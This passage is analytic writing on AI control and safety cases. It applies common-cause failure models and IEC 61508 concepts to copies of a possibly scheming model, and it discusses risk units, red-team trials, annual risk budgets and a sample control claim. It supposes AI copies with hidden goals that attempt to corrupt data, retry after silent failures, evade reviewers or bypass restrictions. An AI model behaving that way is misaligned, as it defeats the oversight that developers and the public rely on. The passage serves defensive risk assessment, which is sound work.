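Engineers have a similar problem with backup equipment. A plant may install two shutdown valves so that one can close if the other sticks, but dirt in the pipe can jam both. This is called a common-cause failure. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* explains such failures with a root cause, which is why a unit failed, and a coupling factor, which is why several did. Here the root cause is the dirt, and the coupling factor is that both valves are in the same pipe.

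IEC 61508 deals with such failures mainly through the beta-factor model. It splits the failure rate λ of each unit into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part covers failures that affect only one unit, and the second covers failures that affect all of them at once. If β is 10%, one in ten of a valve's failures also disables the other valve. Let Q be the chance that a given valve is out of order when the plant needs it. Then

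P(both valves fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

The table shows the result for valves that each fail on one demand in 1,000.

| β | Chance that both valves fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000001 |
| 5% | 0.00005 |
| 12% | 0.00012 |
| 100% | 0.001 |

Even with β at 5%, both valves fail together about 50 times as often as they would if they were independent. With β at 100%, the second valve adds no protection.

IEC 61508 provides a checklist of about 40 questions for estimating β, covering topics such as physical separation, staff training and differences in design. According to Rausand, it gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and for equipment such as valves. Real values can be higher. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance reports from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and suggested values between 11% and 20%,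 depending on the equipment, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. For shutdown valves, the figure rose from 5% to 12%, which more than doubles the chance of a double failure in the table. The number of common-cause failures also varied greatly between installations, so a value from one site may not suit another.

Copies of one AI model have far more in common than two valves. Rausand treats coupling factors as similarities, and his list includes the same design, software, procedures and environment. Copies of a model share the first two by definition, and copies in one deployment usually share the others. If training gave the model a hidden goal, every copy starts with it. The checklist can't supply a β for this, because IEC limits the method to hardware-related common-cause failures. A developer should assume that β is close to 100% for scheming that is already present when the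 deployment begins.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and a company runs 1,000 copies of it. There is then a 99% chance that no copy has the goal and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do, so the expected number is ten. The expected number would also be ten if each copy had an independent 1% chance, but then at least one copy would almost certainly have the goal. A forecast of expected diffuse harm might be the same in both cases. But a company that prepared for ten hostile agents would have prepared for a situation that can't arise, because it would have either none or 100 times that many.

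Copies are also poor checks on each other. If a company uses a second copy to check the work of the first, and each misses 1% of errors, the pair would miss 0.01% if their mistakes were independent. If the copies share half their mistakes, the pair misses about 0.5%.

The beta-factor model is still too simple for AI agents. It allows a failure to affect either one unit or all of them, as Rausand points out, but the attack on Hugging Face involved 700 of 1,200 agents. These agents also ran on more than one AI model, so using different models doesn't guarantee that agents fail independently if they can communicate. Other failure models assign a separate probability to each number of simultaneous failures, but engineers estimate those probabilities by counting past events, and AI developers have very few to count.

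Hauge and colleagues counted failures as common-cause only if they were discovered during the same test or at about the same time. That is reasonable for valves, but copies of a scheming model might attempt harmful actions months apart for the same reason, and a developer using this rule would record those attempts as independent. Whenever Hauge and colleagues found a fault in design or maintenance, they also asked whether it could have caused several failures. Similarly, a developer who catches one copy in an attempt should treat it as evidence about every other copy, including those with no recorded attempts.

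The value of a clean record as evidence also depends on the type of failure. In the earlier example, a million copies could complete 3 billion agent-hours. If those hours were free of failures, they would be nearly as informative about accidental mistakes that vary from run to run as the same number of hours from separate machines. But they would count as a test of only one model when the concern is a hidden goal, because all the copies would share it.

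## How to state a control result as a risk target

A developer reporting a control result has to choose the unit carefully, because some figures can improve while the safeguards stay the same. The table compares seven options.

| Unit | What it measures | What must stay the same | What it can be compared with | How it can improve without added safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared deployment | Chance of catastrophe over the whole period, under the worst attack policy | Period, copies, tasks, permissions, safeguards and attackers considered | A limit for the same period, or other safeguards on the same deployment | Split one deployment into several, or search less hard for attacks |
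| Attempt | Chance that an attack succeeds, if the AI makes one | Attacker, safeguards and choice of opportunity | Other safeguards against the same attack | Average in weak attacks |
| Detection | Expected successes before the first detection | What counts as a detection, and the response to it | Other safeguards with the same response | Count alerts that come too late |
| Share of actions inspected | Chance that reviewers look at a given action | How reviewers choose actions and how well they check them | Other review plans for the same work | Check more actions less carefully |
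| Useful work | Risk accepted per completed task | Amount and kind of work | Other safeguards that complete the same work | Add easy, harmless tasks |
| Hour | Average number of failures per hour | Tasks, run length and a cause that doesn't depend on timing | Accident rates on similar runs | Leave idle copies running |
| Action | Share of actions that are bad | Definition of an action and mix of actions | Random samples of the same kind of work | Count smaller steps as actions |

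The figure for a declared deployment is control safety expressed as a risk, so a regulator can compare it directly with a limit for the same period. Its weakness is that the developer decides where one deployment ends and the next begins. Under a limit of 1% per deployment, a company could declare twelve monthly deployments with a risk of 0.75% each. Each would meet the limit, but together they would allow a risk of up to 9% for the year.

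The failure rate per attempt depends on which attacks the red team counts. If 3 of its 200 best attacks succeed, the rate is 1.5%. If it adds 800 clumsy attacks that all fail, the rate falls to 0.3%, although the safeguards haven't changed. The developer should therefore report the rate for the most effective attack. But the highest measured rate may be partly due to luck. If a red team tries 50 kinds of attack 100 times each, and every kind has a true success rate of 1%, there is about a 60% chance that at least one kind shows a rate of 4% or more. Testers can correct for this by repeating the attack with the highest measured rate in a fresh set of trials.

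The number of successes per detection, s/d in the earlier notation, suits harm that continues until detection stops the AI, such as repeated small thefts. A developer could lower this number by counting alerts as detections even when they arrive after the money is gone or nobody follows them up.

The share of actions inspected measures reviewers' effort better than it measures protection. Reviewers who inspect 10% of an agent's actions and recognise 90% of the bad ones among them catch 9% of all bad actions. If they instead skim half the actions and recognise 15% of the bad ones among them, they catch 7.5%.

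Rates per hour and per action are useful for accidents and diffuse harm, but the developer has to define the unit and use it consistently. If a coding agent submits 1,000 changes and two are harmful, its failure rate is 0.2% per change. If each change takes 50 small steps and the developer counts those instead, the same two harmful changes give a rate of 0.004% per step.

### Reading an attempt as a demand

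Of the seven units, the failure rate per attempt is the closest to a measure used in safety standards, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) in IEC 61508. If each attempt counts as a demand, the safeguards around Balesni and colleagues' data-preparation agent fail on 0.75% of demands. That is a PFD of 0.0075, which is in the band for safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

The developer still could not claim SIL 2, because a PFD is an average over demands that come from outside the system. Suppose a shutdown valve develops hidden faults at a rate of two per million hours and is tested once a year. It almost certainly works just after a test, but by the next one there is a 1.7% chance that it has failed. The average over the year is 0.88%, which is in the SIL 2 band. That average is the right figure for pressure surges, which can arrive at any time. But a saboteur who knew the test dates would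 cause a surge just before a test, when the valve's chance of failure is in the SIL 1 band.

For a single attempt, safeguards that fail 0.75% of the time in the worst case arguably deserve at least the same grade as a valve that averages 0.75%, because a maximum is stricter than an average. This assumes that the testers have found the worst case. But engineers multiply a PFD by the frequency of demands, and an AI that chooses its attempts has no such frequency. The PFD bands also apply only to functions that have to act at most once a year, and an AI might make an attempt every day. The developer therefore has to limit the total risk in some other way, for example by ending the deployment at the first detection, which caps the risk at s/(s + d).

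A SIL also requires evidence of how engineers developed the system, which a red team's results don't provide, however few attacks succeed.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) see a possible counterpart to SILs in the levels that AI companies have set for themselves, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. They think equivalent industry standards could help clarify how companies manage risk, despite long-standing reservations about SILs. However, the companies' levels start from what a model can do, while a SIL grades how reliably protection works. A grade for control would need to specify the response to a detection and, like the security levels in IEC 62443, the attacker. Until such a grade exists, a developer can state the result in words, such as "this attacker succeeds in at most 0.75% of attempts".

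### Comparing safeguards at equal usefulness

A developer could reduce the risk to zero by blocking everything the AI does. A control result therefore needs a second number, usefulness, which is the share of the AI's work that still gets done with the safeguards in place. If an agent would complete 1,000 tasks without safeguards and completes 900 with them, its usefulness is 90%.

Safeguards reduce usefulness when they block honest work, delay it or deny the AI permissions it needs. Ending the deployment at the first detection can be especially disruptive, because reviewers sometimes mistake honest work for an attack. If they wrongly end the deployment on 1 honest action in 100,000, an agent that takes 100,000 actions has only a 37% chance of finishing the period. For a 95% chance, they could make this mistake on no more than about 1 action in 2 million. A developer who relies on a strict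 response to detection therefore has to show that reviewers can tell attacks from errors.

Usefulness doesn't measure how much computing the safeguards use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing that the monitored models use. The models might still complete every task, which would keep usefulness at 100%. But if the company monitors everything on a fixed computing budget, it can run about 17% fewer tasks.

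Most safeguards have adjustable settings, such as how suspicious an action must look before a person checks it. A stricter setting usually lowers both risk and usefulness. In this invented example, a developer tests two safeguards at several settings on the same year-long deployment and against the same attacker.

| Usefulness | Total risk with safeguard A | Total risk with safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
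| 95% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

B is better for a company that needs at least 90% of the work done, and A is better for one that can manage with 80%. A at 80% has a quarter of the risk of B at 95%, but much of that difference comes from blocking more work. Comparing the safeguards within one row avoids this problem and requires no conversion, since both figures are total risks over the same deployment.

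Dividing the total risk by the number of completed tasks assumes that risk grows in proportion to work, so it can mislead as a way to take usefulness into account. An agent that completes 10,000 tasks with a total risk of 1% has a risk of one in a million per task. If the company adds 90,000 routine tasks that give the agent no opportunity for harm, the risk per task falls to one in 10 million, but the total risk is still 1%.

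The ratio can also favour a safeguard that exceeds the company's risk limit. Suppose safeguard C lets an agent complete 9,000 tasks with a total risk of 0.9%, and safeguard D lets it complete 5,000 with a total risk of 0.6%. C has the lower risk per task, but a company with a limit of 0.7% has to choose D. It can't assume that stopping after 7,000 tasks would bring C down to 0.7%, because the AI might make its best attempt before then.

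### An annual budget

A company that wants a yearly limit can divide it among deployments instead of hours. If it accepts a 1% risk for the year and plans four deployments, it can allow each a risk of 0.25%. Let Aᵢ be a catastrophe in deployment i. Then

P(A₁ or A₂ or A₃ or A₄) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + P(A₄) ≤ 4 × 0.25% = 1%

The sum counts a year with two catastrophes twice, so it can overstate the risk but never understate it. This is true whether or not the deployments are independent, so the company doesn't need to know if they are. If they are independent and each is exactly at its limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 0.996%. If the same hidden fault would cause a catastrophe in all four or in none, that chance is 0.25%.

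The shares can be unequal. The company could give 0.7% to its most valuable deployment and 0.1% to each of the other three. A two-week deployment may need as large a share as a five-month one.

Each deployment's figure has to account for what happened in earlier deployments. An AI in the first deployment might leave behind a stolen password that a later AI could use, much as some agents in the AI Security Institute's July test reused what an earlier agent had left. If testers assume the second deployment starts from a clean system, its figure of 0.25% may be too low.

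The company shouldn't reuse a deployment's share of the risk budget after that deployment ends safely. Otherwise it could give the whole 1% to the first deployment, see no catastrophe, and give the whole 1% to the second. Over four deployments, it would have accepted a risk of up to 4%. It also shouldn't reclaim half a share when a deployment ends halfway through, since the AI may have had its best opportunity in the first half.

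A regulator has to consider the total risk across years and companies. A limit of 1% a year allows up to 10% over ten years, and ten companies with the same limit could together reach 10% in one year. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a far stricter limit as an illustration, a chance below 1 in 10 million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Although this limit is stated per year, it is a limit on a total because it covers everything the system does in that year.

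The size of the limit determines whether a red team can provide the evidence. By the rule of three, testers need about 1,200 independent trials of the worst attack, with no successes, to support a limit of 0.25% with 95% confidence. For a quarter of the limit in the illustration by Buhl and colleagues, they would need about 120 million trials. A control evaluation alone can't support a limit that low, so a developer would also need evidence that the model is unable or unlikely to attack. Buhl and colleagues base their illustration on inability.

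The company also has to account for statistical error. If it tests each of the four limits separately at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one test series gives too low a bound can be as high as 20%. To keep this chance within 5%, it can use 98.75% confidence for each deployment, which requires about 1,750 trials without a success instead of 1,200.

### A model claim

In a 2024 post on safety cases, AISI notes that a safety case for AI control has to specify the deployment environment, the control mechanisms and any limits on the red team, such as whether it may keep trying new ways to override the model's training. A claim for one quarter of the annual budget might read as follows (all details are invented):

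> From 1 January to 31 March 2027, the company will run up to 100 copies of version 1 of its model to prepare training data. The copies will have no internet access and no authority to change their own permissions. The chance that they corrupt the data of a released model in this period is at most 0.25%, even if all the copies want to do so, can work together, and know every safeguard except which outputs reviewers will pick at random. If reviewers confirm an attempt, the company will stop all copies within 30 minutes and will not restart them without a new assessment. A red team ran 1,800 independent trials of the most effective attack it found, continuing each trial until the attack succeeded or reviewers caught it. None succeeded, which supports the 0.25% limit for that attack with 98.75% confidence. The limit does not cover better attacks that the red team did not find.

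Continuing each trial to the end matters because an AI can try again after a silent failure. If the red team stopped after one attempt, it would need to estimate s and d separately and assume that they stay the same from one attempt to the next. A trial that runs to the end also covers the repeated attempts, including the case where a silent failure reveals a gap in the monitoring.

The trials must also resemble normal work. Reviewers who know that every second output is an attack will be more alert than they would be after three months without one. Testers can hide the attacks among ordinary outputs, but the trials then require many more outputs. If one output in 100 is an attack, 1,800 trials require 180,000 outputs, even if every trial needs only one attempt.

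The trials also have to assume a realistic delay before shutdown. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitoring system raising a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An attack could therefore continue for about an hour after the system raises a concern. If the trials assumed an immediate shutdown, they would count some successful attacks as detections.

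The company names a specific harm in its claim because "catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident as its example of severe harm, while Buhl and colleagues use 1,000 deaths, so a 0.25% chance of catastrophe would mean a different risk under each threshold. A threshold for single incidents could also miss losses that build up over many incidents, so a developer concerned about diffuse harm should set a limit on total losses.

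The 98.75% accounts only for chance variation in the trials. It does not show that the red team found the best attack, and neither would more trials of the same attack. The developer has to argue for that separately, by showing that the red team had enough skill, time, information and incentive to find a better attack if one existed. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The claim states a scope and an objective and summarises some of the evidence, but the developer still has to supply the argument that connects them.

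### When a change calls for a new assessment

According to its framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which this justification might no longer hold. For the model claim, those conditions include a longer period, a different model version and more copies.

The company may be able to extend the deployment beyond 31 March without new trials, because the red team continued every attack until it succeeded or reviewers caught it, so the results already allow for repeated attempts. But the company first has to check whether the extra months bring opportunities that the red team never tested, such as a holiday with few reviewers or a new source of data. If the original result had assumed a single attempt, the company would also have to show that the AI could still make only one. And if it assesses the extra months as a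 separate deployment, it has to give them their own share of the annual budget.

Failures during use can force a new assessment before the period ends. During limited internal use of a long-running model, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

A model update changes the attacker, but the developer can prepare for small updates by testing with an attacker more capable than the current model. In their illustration, Buhl and colleagues include a similar margin to cover a year of expected gains from better prompting and tools, as well as some additional training. Once the model exceeds these margins, the developer has to prepare a new safety case.

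Companies might instead wait for a model to reach a set level of capability before repeating the trials. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass such a threshold. OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. Its chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. An update that adds such a technique could make a model much better at planning an attack while barely changing its perplexity. For control, it is safer to name the model version in the claim and repeat the trials after an update, unless the developer can show that the earlier margin covers the update.

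Running more copies of an AI creates more opportunities for failure and more work for the same reviewers. If reviewers can check 500 outputs a day and each copy produces 100, they can check 5% of the outputs from 100 copies but only 1.7% from 300. A company that expects to expand can test its safeguards with 300 copies from the start and state that number as the maximum in its claim. It can then add copies up to that limit without a new assessment.

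A model needs an assessment when it moves to a new setting, even if the model and the number of copies stay the same. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it moves to outside users. In research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and trains frontier models without live internet access. After release, it depends more on the model's alignment and on controls in the system around it. A control result from the isolated setting would therefore measure protection that the released model no longer has.

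### Current safety-case practice

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

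Several of the proposed rules would strengthen a control claim. The journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone from another team would write a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team would have to respond. Each senior leader who reviews the safety documentation could veto the training run. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. The company would also have a plan to pause all related training if it found something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security weakness. An automatic pause is easier to include in a control claim than a promise that staff will respond, because testers can measure how quickly the run pauses.

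The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the full list is a good target but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would most like OpenAI to count any attempt at misaligned behaviour as an incident, even if safeguards prevent it or the model strategically abandons it. Counting such attempts also matters for the total risk, because an AI that staff leave running after a blocked attempt can keep trying.

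According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. It is harder to make a claim about a training run than about a deployment because the model changes throughout the run. The developer could divide the run into stages, test the latest version after each one and give every stage a share of the risk budget. Each share would have to cover the most capable version that could emerge before the next test.

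In a March 2026 critique, Feakins and colleagues raise a more basic objection to safety cases that concentrate on deployment. They think such a case too often amounts to a developer saying that it tested a finished model and found no problem. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not because test aircraft don't crash. Safety cases in their field therefore cover a system from development until it leaves service. They criticise Clymer and colleagues for tying the argument to a deployment window.

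The model claim also has a deployment window, so the criticism applies to it if a company offers it as the whole safety case. But the evidence for a control result comes from attacks on the safeguards, not from a model's good behaviour in tests, and a company can't budget its total risk without stating a time period. The critique better supports making the claim one part of a longer record that also explains how the company tried to avoid training a scheming model and what it will do after deployment begins.

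Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, such as one for pretraining alone, because decisions at one stage affect the others. OpenAI's proposal calls for the pre-deployment evidence they want but is open to this objection. Its later reviews between research, internal use and release connect the stages better, if reviewers use what they learned at earlier stages. For example, if a model often tried to bypass restrictions during training, the team that tests its safeguards in deployment should know how.

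Feakins and colleagues also discuss the risk that remains once a system is within its limit. Under the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", someone has to take responsibility for the remaining risk and reduce it further unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For a company with a limit of 0.25%, meeting the limit would therefore not be enough. If an extra check would lower the risk to 0.05% and reduce usefulness from 90% to 89%, the company should normally add the check.
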